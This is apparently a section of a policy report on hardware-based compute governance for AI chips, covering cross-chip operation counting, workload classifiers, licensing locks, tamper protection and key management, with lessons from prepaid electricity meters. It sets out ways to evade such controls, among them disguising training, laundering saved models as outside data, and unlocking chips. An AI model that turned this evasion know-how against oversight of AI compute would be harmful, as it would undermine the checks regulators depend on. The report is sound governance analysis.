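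### Counting across chips

Petrie and Aarne's answer is to attach the count to the data. Whenever a flexHEG chip sends a result to another chip, it also sends a record of all the operations that could have contributed to that result. The interlock, through which everything entering or leaving the chip passes, keeps the record as a log with one entry per source. It works like this:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, leaving it off long enough to erase its memory.
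2. Each interlock creates a new identity number for the session and sets its own count to zero. The count rises as its chip works.
3. Before sending data to another chip, the interlock sends its entire log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources it has not seen before. If a source is already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The number of operations behind a piece of data is the sum of all the entries in its log.

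Keeping a separate entry for each chip avoids counting the same work more than once, which a single running total would do, although it would be simpler. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a running total, chip B also sends back a count of 3,000. If chip A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. With separate entries, chip A receives a log with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B. It leaves its own entry unchanged and adds the entry for chip B, which gives a total of 3,000.

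This error would quickly make the total useless in training, because chips exchange results after every step. If two chips with equal totals each added the other's total to their own, both totals would double at every exchange. After 30 exchanges, they would be about a billion times their starting value, even if neither chip had done any more work. Keeping the highest count for each source avoids this because a source's count never falls during a session, so its highest value is also its latest.

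The operation log is fairly small and grows only when a new source joins. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the identity number and 12 bytes for the count, which is enough for totals up to about 8 × 10²⁸. A million sources take up 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. A full record of every calculation would be far larger. They estimate that each chip would generate about 10 kilobytes a second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte every second.

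Petrie and Aarne consider a 30-megabyte log insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically send one another. Whether it is depends on how the chips divide up their messages. A fast network card carries about 100 gigabytes a second. If a chip sent a thousand small messages a second and put the full log in front of each one, the logs would take up 30% of that capacity. Petrie and Aarne propose that intermediate points in the network summarize groups of chips. The problem would be smaller for a cluster of 10,000 chips, whose full log is only 0.3 megabytes.

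During a long transmission, a chip might keep calculating after it has sent the log and add the new results to the end of the same message. To account for this, the interlock adds a margin to its own count in advance and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds that margin. It also holds back incoming data until the transmission ends. The margin makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest figure for each source.

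A finished model can leave the cluster with a signed certificate that lists every source. If someone later combines two models, the certificates show which sources they share, so the operations from those sources count only once.

Any weakness in the meter on each chip carries over to the scheme. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get a local count from performance counters, from the code the chip executes, or from its power use. An error in the exchange rate for 8-bit numbers would affect every log in the cluster. The logs also leave out chips that never send anything. If a thousand chips each try to produce a useful example for training and only ten pass one on, the log omits the other 990.

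### Data from outside

A developer could try to hide earlier operations from the count by saving a partly trained model, erasing the logs, and loading the model again as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock records the amount and a digital fingerprint of all data that arrives from outside.

An auditor could clear such data by inspecting samples, checking where they came from, and signing a statement that people created the data with that fingerprint. Text written by another AI model would fail this audit and need its own certificate of operations. Auditors would have to recognize such text, which is much harder than spotting a file full of model weights.

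The interlock could let in small amounts of data without an explanation, as long as it kept a running total. That seems workable for customers' questions, because a million questions of a kilobyte each total one gigabyte, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes.

A delay could replace the audit. The developer registers the fingerprint with an auditor or on a public blockchain, and the chip accepts the data only after a set time has passed. Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds might be enough against clusters that train parts of one model simultaneously, because such clusters have to exchange results constantly. But the delay would have to last months to work against a developer who runs the parts one after another.

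Petrie and Aarne give an example in which chips halt a run at 10²⁶ operations and accept outside data only after three months. A developer who wants to reach 10²⁷ has to divide the work into ten segments. The delays add up to 27 months, on top of the running time, because the first segment can start immediately and ten segments have only nine gaps between them. Petrie and Aarne instead count ten restarts and conclude that the project would take at least 30 months.

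How much time that adds depends on cluster size. With the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, each segment takes 29 days, so the project lasts about 36 months instead of under 10. With a million such chips, each segment takes about three days and the whole project takes about 28 months, which is less than the supposed minimum.

The delay slows the training of each model without reducing total computing. While one model waits out its three months, the cluster can work on others, and with 29-day segments, four projects taking turns would keep it almost fully occupied. An issuer wanting to limit total computing would still need a compute budget for the cluster.

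### Training, experiments and customers

A count of operations does not show what they were for, because the same matrix multiplications are used to train a model, test a new idea or answer a customer's question. A regulator needs other information to tell these uses apart.

Several groups have tried to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model, by patterns in a chip's behavior, such as how steadily it works and how much data it exchanges with other chips. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in settings where nobody was trying to deceive them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) addresses deception with a classifier trained on more than 1,400 labeled records. In its collection, 59 of the 93 training workloads were disguised as something else. Kimpson and colleagues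 caution that such classifiers still lose accuracy on disguised work.

Electrical measurements look more promising. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a chip draws while idle, training and running models, then built a detector using only recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, separate detectors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work.

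FlexHEG could examine the calculations themselves. In one version that Petrie and Aarne describe, the developer declares each operation and the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample to check. They also suggest keeping old usage logs and rescanning them as classifiers improve. A developer who escapes detection today might then be caught later, though this would deter only a developer who cares about being caught.

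Even a perfect test for training would not isolate research. An experiment is often a small training run. An AI system that writes code for a laboratory's next model performs inference, as it would for a paying customer. Some training methods also have the model generate huge numbers of practice answers, so training itself can involve a good deal of inference.

The log of a finished model also omits the research behind it. A team might run a thousand experiments to find a better training method, then add the result to the next program as a few lines of code. Those lines amount to a few kilobytes of outside data, and the new model's log doesn't include the operations used in the experiments.

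## How secure must the meter and the licensing keys be?

A license has to hold against the chip's owner, who can take the chip apart and may badly want to run it without permission. Most computer security instead protects a machine's owner from outsiders. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) lists ways an owner might get around a firmware lock, and Petrie's 2025 paper does the same for the embedded lock. Together, the two lists give the scheme seven requirements.

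| What must hold | Proposed protection |
|---|---|
| Only the issuer can make licenses | A signature that the chip checks with a public key its owner cannot replace |
| Each license works once | A permanent record of the last license number, or a new nonce for each request |
| Each license works on one chip | An identity number that the owner can read but not change |
| The count is accurate | Several meters that the chip compares with one another |
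| No useful work avoids the lock | An audit of the chip's layout, to confirm that several locks control every path for data and arithmetic |
| Old firmware cannot return | A minimum version number that can only rise |
| Nobody can use the lock to steal data, corrupt results or block a licensed owner | Audits of the design, and dissection of sample chips to look for hidden changes |

The first three protections rely mostly on standard cryptography. The meter is harder to protect because someone with physical access may be able to interfere with its readings. Comparing several meters helps only if a mismatch carries a penalty, so Petrie proposes that the chip discard the rest of its allowance when the meters disagree. An honest owner with a faulty meter would also lose that allowance.

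Rollback protection also doesn't force chips to install updates. If the manufacturer signs a flawed firmware release and later corrects it, a chip that never installs the correction keeps its old minimum version number and will run the flawed release indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants thorough testing before each release and a signed report from each chip showing that its minimum version number has gone up.

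### Why one broken chip matters little

At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier, 100 unlocked chips would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 10,000 would need nine and a half months. This explains why Petrie sets his threshold at 10,000 chips and worries most about methods that are cheap to repeat.

A flaw in the lock's logic may take years to find but cost almost nothing to exploit on each additional chip, whereas physical changes take equipment and skilled labor every time. Even so, the cost of physically defeating the lock has to be high for each chip. The main adversary in Petrie's 2025 paper is a secret project with $1 billion, or $100,000 for each of 10,000 chips, so a lock that cost a few thousand dollars per chip to defeat would not stop it.

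Protecting an AI model from theft is harder in this respect, because a thief may need to break only one device that holds the model's weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that run only signed code and protect a model even when someone attacks the hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance to protect their models anyway, and a licensing scheme could use it. But a company guarding its own models has no reason to make its chips resist tampering by the company itself.

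A tight quota needs better security than a loose one. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and a quota that lets each run a quarter of the time. If it secretly unlocks 10,000 of them and runs those constantly, its total computing rises by 30%. If the quota let every chip run all the time, the company would gain nothing by unlocking them.

### Companies, covert groups and states

CNAS sorts the settings for these devices by how much an adversary will spend and whether it minds being caught. A company under inspection minds a great deal, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to tell only a few trusted employees about the tampering and to alter no more chips than it could plausibly report as lost. It might prefer a firmware flaw that it could later pass off as an accident. Ansari thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can, in principle, deal with most of what a company would try. Fear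 of whistleblowers is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

A well-funded covert group, such as a smuggling operation with its own laboratory, does not expect inspectors. Ansari thinks such a group could physically attack selected chips, and he doubts that Petrie's blocks of 40,000 transistors have room for the necessary defenses against leaked secrets and deliberately induced errors. Leaks are less of a concern in the main design, because a block that checks signatures with a public key holds no secret. Even if the defenses against induced errors tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5% of the transistors on an H100.

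A state that holds the chips openly could assign thousands of experts to defeating their security, and it may have helped design or manufacture them. Ansari thinks altering thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state. He is more concerned that a state would plant a weakness in every chip during design or production. Petrie and Aarne are less sure about the limits of physical attacks. They think a state could make exploiting a hardware weakness routine, and that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. Knowing the cost per chip would settle the disagreement, but there is no public estimate.

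### Tamper evidence and tamper response

A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has opened it, but does not stop anyone from doing so. A tamper-responsive device automatically reacts to tampering, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat.

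Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. This standard suits a company, or a state that wants to appear to be keeping a treaty. Inspectors could examine a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner has altered 1,000 chips out of 100,000, a sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognize an altered chip when they see it. If the owner has altered only ten, which would hardly matter, the chance falls to 3%.

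Evidence of tampering does not help against a smuggler whom inspectors cannot find or a state that has openly left the agreement. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper-responsive enclosure wherever the chip must enforce rules by itself. In a typical design, a fine mesh of conductors runs through the enclosure's walls, and sensors monitor its electrical properties. If they detect a change, the device has to disable the chip permanently before the intruder reaches the lock. Erasing the user's data would protect secrets but leave the intruder with a working chip. The sensors also need a battery, because otherwise an owner could unplug the device before tampering with it.

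Such enclosures are awkward in a data center. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through an otherwise sealed wall. Technicians also need to replace broken parts. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unplanned interruptions. They suggest sealing in spare chips so that a group could keep working after a few had failed.

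False alarms could be worse than breakdowns, since a single one might destroy a working chip. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 had one false alarm per century, the cluster would have 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, notes that a device that destroys itself when frozen may not survive a trip in an aircraft's hold, and he has bought security modules on eBay that were dead on arrival.

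The best evidence that strong enclosures are possible comes from hardware security modules, the small sealed computers that banks use to guard their keys. The US government rates them under the four-level FIPS 140 standard. The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it and never found a way through the hardware, but they did find flaws in the banking software most customers ran on it, which attackers could use to extract its secrets. Anderson also describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, and says experts often find level 3 devices easy to attack.

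In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. That record is good, but it covers small cards that produce far less heat than an AI chip, and a state that had broken one would have strong reason to keep it secret. The US standards institute, NIST, rates IBM's 4770 module at level 4 in *Certificate #4558*, which expires on September 21, 2026. *Certificate #3164*, for the older 4767, is already on NIST's historical list. A regulator would have to decide what to do about chips that outlast their certificates, although expiry does not mean that anyone has broken the device.

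### Stolen and lost keys

Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could bypass all of this protection by signing unlimited licenses for every chip that trusts the key, without touching the hardware. If the issuer lost its only copy of the key, those chips would stop when their allowances ran out, and nobody could restart them.

A firmware lock depends on the manufacturer's key as well, because whoever holds that key can sign firmware that has no lock in it. Petrie warns that a dishonest employee might be enough to defeat the lock. The embedded lock avoids this problem because the issuer's public key is built into the circuits, where new firmware cannot change it. But the issuer cannot change it either, so a stolen private key would work for the rest of the chip's life.

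Petrie's main answer is to require signatures from several parties. The table shows what happens with five keyholders under different rules.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Keys that can be lost safely | Refusals that block a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft and the worst against loss, and it lets any one party shut down every chip. Requiring three of five is a compromise. If each key had a 5% chance of being stolen over the life of the chips, and the thefts were independent, the chance of three or more being stolen would be about 0.1%. The thefts might not be independent, because if all five parties kept their keys in the same model of security module, a single flaw could expose every key. Anderson reports that in 2019 two researchers found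 a flaw in a commercial module that let them extract all its secrets.

People also undermine shared control for the sake of convenience. Banks used to split a master key between two or three officials, and Anderson found that managers often gave all the parts to the maintenance engineer to save effort. The temptation would be strong here, because the keys would be in constant use. A large cluster with embedded locks would need a billion licenses at each renewal, and under a three-of-five rule those would take three billion signatures. Nobody could produce that many with keys locked in a vault, so the keys would have to sit in machines that sign automatically. Each party would then need its own way to check what its machine was signing.

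Separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. An issuer with a million chips would need 100 keys to keep each batch to 10,000 chips, or 500 if five parties each held one key per batch. This helps only if the keys for different batches are stored separately, since a thief who broke into a vault holding all 100 could take them all. Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, which guards against loss but gives thieves more places to try.

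The choice of keyholders is political as well as technical. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for the shared governance of AI agents, treats the signing key as the governing authority and suggests that a regulator, an escrow service or a set number of representatives could hold it.

### What is ready and what still needs research

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware in April 2026, including most of the parts discussed here.

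| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers | Currently deployable |
| Signed licenses that rely on existing commercial security hardware | Near-term |
| Signed licenses that withstand a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip counting of operations | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs with keys held by several parties | Speculative |

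"Near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering, "requires R&D" means that no working prototype exists, and "speculative" means that nobody has a clear plan for building the mechanism. Ansari based the ratings on published work, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The lowest rating is a little surprising, since checking several signatures is routine. His doubts are about who the signing parties are, how they manage their keys and what happens when one of them doesn't answer.

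The research needs listed by O'Gara and colleagues explain why so much sits in the middle of the scale. Today's secure boot, counters and protected memory were designed for other threats and need to be tested against an owner with a strong motive to break them. Most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, not processors that draw hundreds of watts. If the makers of AI chips won't cooperate, outside researchers may have to experiment on reprogrammable chips. The tools for examining and altering chips are also getting cheaper, so a lock that is too expensive to defeat when the chip is new may become affordable to defeat later.

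### Should a partly secure version come first?

Petrie wanted to release the firmware lock as soon as it was ready, although he acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it. The lock would cover chips years before better hardware arrived, and that hardware would use the same licenses and approval process. CNAS also favored stages, beginning with firmware on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, then adding tamper evidence and eventually something close to tamper-proofing. It recommended a public prize to encourage researchers to find weaknesses in current chips before much depended on the lock. Petrie wanted testers with no ties to the manufacturers, because manufacturers might care more about low costs and satisfied customers than about security.

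Ansari warns that proposals ignoring determined adversaries could "create a false sense of security" and delay something better. Petrie and Aarne reply, in effect, that no agreement needs perfect security, only enough to make cheating more trouble than it is worth for most parties. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. It is not a reassuring one, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program while it was a member.

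How secure the lock must be depends largely on what a government gives up in return for it. If the government adds a weak lock to chips it would have let a buyer have anyway, and the lock fails, it is no worse off, provided it has kept up its other checks. If it allows a sale it would otherwise have refused, it can't get the chips back when the lock fails. The sales that might win manufacturers over are of this second kind. There is therefore a strong case for releasing the firmware lock early as an extra precaution, but only a weak case for relaxing export controls because of it. The case for using the lock to enforce a tight research budget is weaker still, because an owner would gain from every chip it unlocked.

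## What have earlier metered and licensed devices shown?

James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents by fitting each engine with a sealed revolution counter, which his inspectors read to calculate royalties. Ross Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020) traces this idea to electronic devices that count, lock and accept renewed permission. The prepaid electricity meter is the closest of these to offline licensing. It sits in the home of a customer who may want to cheat, often has no network connection, and must still verify that each new permission is genuine.

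### How a number carries credit to a meter

Anderson worked on the meters for a South African program to bring electricity to three million households. By December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used the resulting design, the Standard Transfer Specification (STS). A customer pays at a shop or online, receives a 20-digit number (a token) and types it into the meter. The meter adds the credit and cuts off the electricity when the credit runs out.

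The 20 digits hold 66 bits of data, whose layout appears in the STS Association's *Token Identifier (TID)*:

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Class and subclass | 6 | The kind of instruction, such as electricity credit |
| Random number | 4 | A random value |
| Token identifier | 24 | Minutes from a fixed base date to the sale |
| Amount | 16 | The credit |
| Checksum | 16 | A value the meter recalculates to check the rest |

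The vending system encrypts all but two of each token's bits with a key unique to the meter, so a token typed into the wrong meter decrypts to nonsense and almost always fails the checksum. In the early systems, a vending machine held one master key for the neighborhood instead of storing a key for every meter. It computed each meter's key by encrypting the meter's identity number with the master key.

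A meter checks tokens with the same secret key that made them, which is riskier than the public-key signatures proposed for AI chips. Anyone who steals a master key can produce credit for every meter under it. However, a digital signature commonly takes 512 bits, or about 155 digits, and few customers would type that into a meter. Chips avoid this problem because they can load their licenses as files.

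To reject used tokens, each meter stores at least the last 50 token identifiers it received. The rules are in the international standard, which the Saudi standards body, SASO, circulated as *Electricity Metering* (2019). A meter refuses a token if its identifier is already on the list or is lower than every identifier there. Otherwise it accepts the token and, if the list is full, drops the lowest identifier. A household can therefore load last week's token after this week's, whereas Petrie's firmware lock would reject the older token.

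The standard also has an optional expiry date for the meter's key, which the utility can set in steps of about 45 days. The meter stores this date and, according to the STS Association, rejects any new token with a later one. The customer then needs a new key before buying more electricity. Credit already loaded keeps working because the meter checks the date in each new token and doesn't use a clock of its own.

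### Faults and fraud

Anderson attributes the real security breaches to "bugs and blunders" that people found by accident and then exploited. One make of meter gave unlimited credit when part of its circuitry failed. Another jumped to maximum credit when the supply voltage dropped from 220 to 180 volts, a condition nobody had specified a test for. Young people in Soweto learned to cause such drops for whole neighborhoods, and the manufacturer had to remove and reprogram 100,000 meters and almost went bankrupt.

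A third make of meter remembered only the last token, so a customer could keep reusing copies of two old tokens by alternating between them. Petrie's firmware lock prevents this by accepting only numbers higher than the last one, and his embedded lock resets to zero when it loses power. Resetting to zero also creates a problem. When lightning destroyed meters, customers claimed refunds for whatever credit they said was left, and a license issuer would face similar claims from operators whose chips failed partway through a license.

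Thieves stole vending machines and used them to sell forged meter tokens in competition with the utility. Stopping one of these "ghost vendors" generally meant changing the key in every local meter. Engineers responded by storing a balance in the vending machine's security chip. Each sale reduced the balance, and the operating company topped it up only after the cash reached the bank. The machines that sign chip licenses could have a similar cap, so that a stolen machine could sign only a limited number of licenses.

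Utilities later moved most vending to central servers, which left fewer machines to steal but made each server a bigger target. In December 2024, the South African utility Eskom disclosed that someone had breached its online vending system and used it to produce fraudulent tokens. Eskom reported weaknesses in both physical and computer security, suspended implicated employees and sped up its purchase of a replacement system (Eskom, 2025). Eskom said there were no new issues with the breach by January 2026 (Burger, 2026, *Eskom reports no new breaches in online vending system*). TechCentral reported that Eskom could not estimate its exposure because it did not know how many illicit tokens were in circulation.

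Simple electricity meters that run on prepaid tokens cannot report which tokens they have accepted. Utilities instead compare the electricity flowing into a group of perhaps 30 houses with the tokens sold to those houses, but Anderson calls the result a noisy signal, partly because customers hoard tokens. By 1981, postage meters, which print prepaid postage on letters, had a better check on reported use. The code that recharged a meter depended partly on the meter's own count of postage used, so a company that reported a false count got a code that did not work. A chip license could likewise depend on the chip's last signed reading.

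### The changeover of November 2024

A 24-bit count of minutes lasts just under 32 years. The STS count began on January 1, 1993, and ran out on November 24, 2024. After that, the count would restart from zero and every meter would reject new tokens as old. Anderson and his colleagues had considered a longer range, but all 66 bits of the token were taken. Counting in two-minute steps would have doubled the range but made it awkward to sell several tokens for one meter at once.

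Every meter with the 1993 base date had to adopt a later base date, clear its list of used tokens and take a new key at the same time. According to the STS Association, the new key was needed because a meter with a cleared list would have accepted old tokens again if they still matched its key. Someone had to type a set of special tokens carrying the new key into each meter. Utilities had to replace any meter that did not support the procedure.

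The standard advised utilities to finish at least a year early and described three ways to deliver the tokens. Technicians could visit every meter, which was thorough but expensive. Utilities could issue the key-change tokens with the customer's next purchase, which was cheap but missed anyone who bought nothing. Utilities could also ask customers to collect the tokens, which was the standard's least preferred method. Since 2014, manufacturers had also been expected to ship meters with the newer base date, to limit the number that needed changing.

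The rollover involved about 70 million meters and more than 500 utilities worldwide, according to Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover*. In Kenya, The Star's *4.2 million customers have updated their prepaid metres* (2024) reported that 4.2 million of 7.4 million meters were ready by July 15. The count reached 5.64 million by August 21, according to Capital Business's *5.64mn prepaid customers update their token meters ahead of August deadline* (2024). At that pace, the rest would have taken more than six weeks, missing Kenya Power's own deadline of August 31 but meeting the actual deadline in November.

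Nigeria's distributors missed their target for upgrading prepaid meters, so the regulator gave them until January 1, 2025, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *NERC extends deadline for meter upgrade to January*. The extension could not change how the meters worked, and they rejected new tokens until they had new keys. Customers could still get their meters to accept tokens again, and one distributor offered the key-change tokens free after the deadline, according to Legit.ng's *DisCo Shares Good News for Nigerians Yet To Upgrade Prepaid Meters*.

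Of Eskom's 7.25 million prepaid customers, about 5.5 million were buying tokens under the new key and about 1.7 million were still buying none, although Eskom (2024) announced that it had successfully converted its customer base. The buyers included some 400,000 people who had not been buying before. The key change therefore got people to buy tokens when ordinary enforcement had not, probably in part by making forged tokens useless. Anderson had predicted that it would put the remaining ghost vendors out of business.

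Anderson also regrets the short counter, and expected the changeover to cost utilities hundreds of millions. Daily Maverick's *Security by design and planned evolution* (2026), a promotional article, instead describes the changeover as a deliberate security renewal. Anderson's account of how the deadline arose is more convincing because he helped design the system, but the renewal did have security benefits.

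AI chips could run into the same problem much sooner. A firmware lock that burns one fuse per license could run out of fuses within two years, and nobody can clear blown fuses the way a new key clears a meter's list. But a data center can load new keys automatically, while meters rely on millions of households to type them in.

### When the owner is a company

Trucking companies are a better guide than households to how a company might behave under a quota, because they can profit from a false record. In Europe, a tachograph records truck drivers' speed and working hours. Anderson cites a survey of 1,060 convictions from before digital tachographs arrived, in which about 70% of the offenses involved no tampering. In a typical case, two drivers swapped trucks halfway through a long trip so that their records appeared to show legal journeys. A developer could do much the same by dividing one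 training run among several nominal owners.

Another 20% or so interfered with the power or signals reaching the device, and about 6% tampered with the device itself. Under 1% used specialized electronics, although Anderson says these were hard to detect and probably more common than that. Later models encrypted the signal from the truck's motion sensor, and cheats responded by giving the sensor false motion to measure. Signed readings from an AI chip would have the same weakness if someone could distort what the meter measures.

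### Licenses and limits on computer chips

Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips contained accelerators, circuits for particular jobs, that stayed off until the customer paid to activate them through Intel On Demand. Customers could pay once for permanent use or pay based on usage. Critics objected that buyers were paying twice for circuits they already had.

Intel's "pay as you go" chip licensing program appears to be over. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. The newer Xeon 6 also lacks the feature, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. An earlier Intel scheme, which sold codes to unlock extra cache memory, also ended quickly after criticism, according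 to TechRadar. None of these reports gives a broken lock as the reason. But few customers may have used the product, so it is better evidence of how buyers react to a lock that mainly benefits the seller than of how secure such a lock is.

Nvidia requires licenses for its virtual GPUs and restricts unlicensed ones in stages. A virtual GPU is a share of a physical graphics chip assigned to one virtual machine, a simulated computer on a server. Without a license, it starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, Nvidia's software caps it at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, the company's platform for general computing. After 24 hours, the cap falls to three frames a second and CUDA stops working. The restrictions are lifted once the machine gets a license.

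This gradual slowdown gives an honest customer time to fix a failed renewal. But the timer starts when the virtual machine boots, so the design relies on customers who mostly intend to pay. Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* also leaves some licensing terms to the customer's contract instead of the software, which works for businesses that Nvidia can sue.

Nvidia's licensing scheme was still in use in November 2026, when the company last updated its documentation. The known problems listed there include machines that fail to get a license after a driver upgrade or because of a network setting, and licenses that stay assigned to machines after a forced shutdown. Any issuer of chip licenses should expect similar failures among customers who have done nothing wrong.

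In 2021, Nvidia tried to limit cryptocurrency mining on a graphics chip without affecting the chip's other uses. Gamers could not get enough graphics cards, partly because miners were buying them. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The scheme did not include a renewable license or a cap on total work. A company spokesman, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, said that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware prevented the limiter's removal.

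Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver that removed the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining in some configurations. A later driver restored the limit and was mandatory for cards shipped from mid-May, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Nvidia also extended the limit to newly made versions of three other cards, according to its announcement *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

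The accident shows how a manufacturer's own software can undo a firmware lock without any attack on the chip. Ethereum mining was also easier to detect than AI research would be, because it followed a fixed, public algorithm, whereas AI developers constantly change their methods. The limiter ignored coins that used very different algorithms, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*.

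### What an unlocked device is worth

Most electricity customers want the supply to continue and can steal only what one home uses. Eskom's estimated losses from theft of all kinds in 2024 were about 23 billion rand for 13.9 billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to 1.65 rand per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a forged token for 50 kilowatt-hours would be worth less than $5. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a forged 6.8-day license for one is worth about $330, and a laboratory could use 100,000 of these licenses at once, for a total of $33 million. A state racing a rival might value them far more.

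Utilities can also tolerate a lot of cheating. At Eskom, 23% of prepaid customers bought no electricity, although some of their homes may have been empty. If 23% of chips were unlocked under the quarter-time quota in the earlier example, total computing would be 69% over the limit.

Eskom could also safely give customers who were not buying electricity until December 13, 19 days after the changeover, to come forward. The same grace period would be riskier for AI chips, because a laboratory with 100,000 unlocked chips could complete about two-thirds of a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time.

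## How long should a license last, and what happens if it is not renewed?

Eskom's grace period delayed a cutoff by 19 days, and every license causes a similar delay. A chip that received a one-week license yesterday will run for six more days, even if the issuer learns today of a reason to stop it. Shorter licenses let an issuer withdraw permission faster, so an owner who is refused renewal can do less computing before the chips stop. But owners have to renew more often, and an interruption in renewals stops more chips.

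### How much computing remains after a refusal

Suppose each license lasts T days, the chips run continuously, and the issuer spreads renewals evenly over time. When the issuer stops renewing, the time left on each chip is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The average is T/2 and the longest is T, so a fleet of N chips can still do N × T/2 chip-days of work. If each chip also has k unused licenses in storage, the average rises to (k + ½)T and the longest to (k + 1)T.

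The table applies this to 100,000 chips, counting three months as 90 days.

| License length | Average time until a chip stops | Longest time | Chip-days left | Chip-days left with one spare license per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12 hours | 1 day | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 350,000 | 1.05 million |
| Three months | 45 days | 90 days | 4.5 million | 13.5 million |

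At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. After being refused renewal, an owner with daily licenses could complete 2% of such a run, and an owner with weekly licenses could complete 12%. An owner with three-month licenses could finish one run and half of another. One spare license per chip triples these figures.

The leftover chip-days are harder to use for one large run than for many small jobs. With weekly licenses, one of the 100,000 chips would stop every six seconds, disrupting any run that included it. The owner could run the 50,000 chips with more than half a week left on their licenses for 3.5 days without interruption, but that would use only half of the 350,000 chip-days, the most any fixed group could provide. Small experiments could easily use the rest.

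Spacing renewals evenly also protects the issuer from bad timing. If an owner renews the whole fleet on the same day and the issuer starts refusing renewals the next morning, the fleet still has almost N × T chip-days of licensed use left, about twice the average.

### The cost of an outage

With shorter licenses, an honest owner's chips also stop sooner when renewals fail. If no licenses arrive for one day and nobody holds spare licenses, all 100,000 chips stop under a daily scheme, about 14,300 under a weekly scheme and about 1,100 under a three-month scheme.

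Any reserve of license time that keeps an honest owner's chips running through an outage also keeps a refused owner's chips running, because in both cases the chips receive no new license. How the reserve is arranged still matters. If the owner renews weekly and holds no spares, a chip might have seven days left when an outage begins, or ten minutes. If the owner instead renews daily and always keeps three days in reserve, every chip has between three and four days left, so all of them survive a three-day outage. After a refusal, chips run for 3.5 days on average under either scheme, but daily renewal lowers the maximum from seven days to four.

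This arrangement takes seven times as many licenses, or 36.5 million a year for the fleet, which a server could easily sign. For embedded locks, a billion signatures per renewal would come to about 11,600 a second. A firmware lock with 100 fuses for recording licenses would use them all in 100 days.

Petrie had outages like these in mind when he suggested licenses that last for days. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss longer periods, but as a way to make owners install new rules. They would let early versions of the rules expire after perhaps a month, so that corrections spread quickly, and lengthen the period as the firmware became more reliable. The period might have to be shortened again if AI began to develop faster. A few months may be tolerable for routine rule changes but is far too slow for an emergency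 stop.

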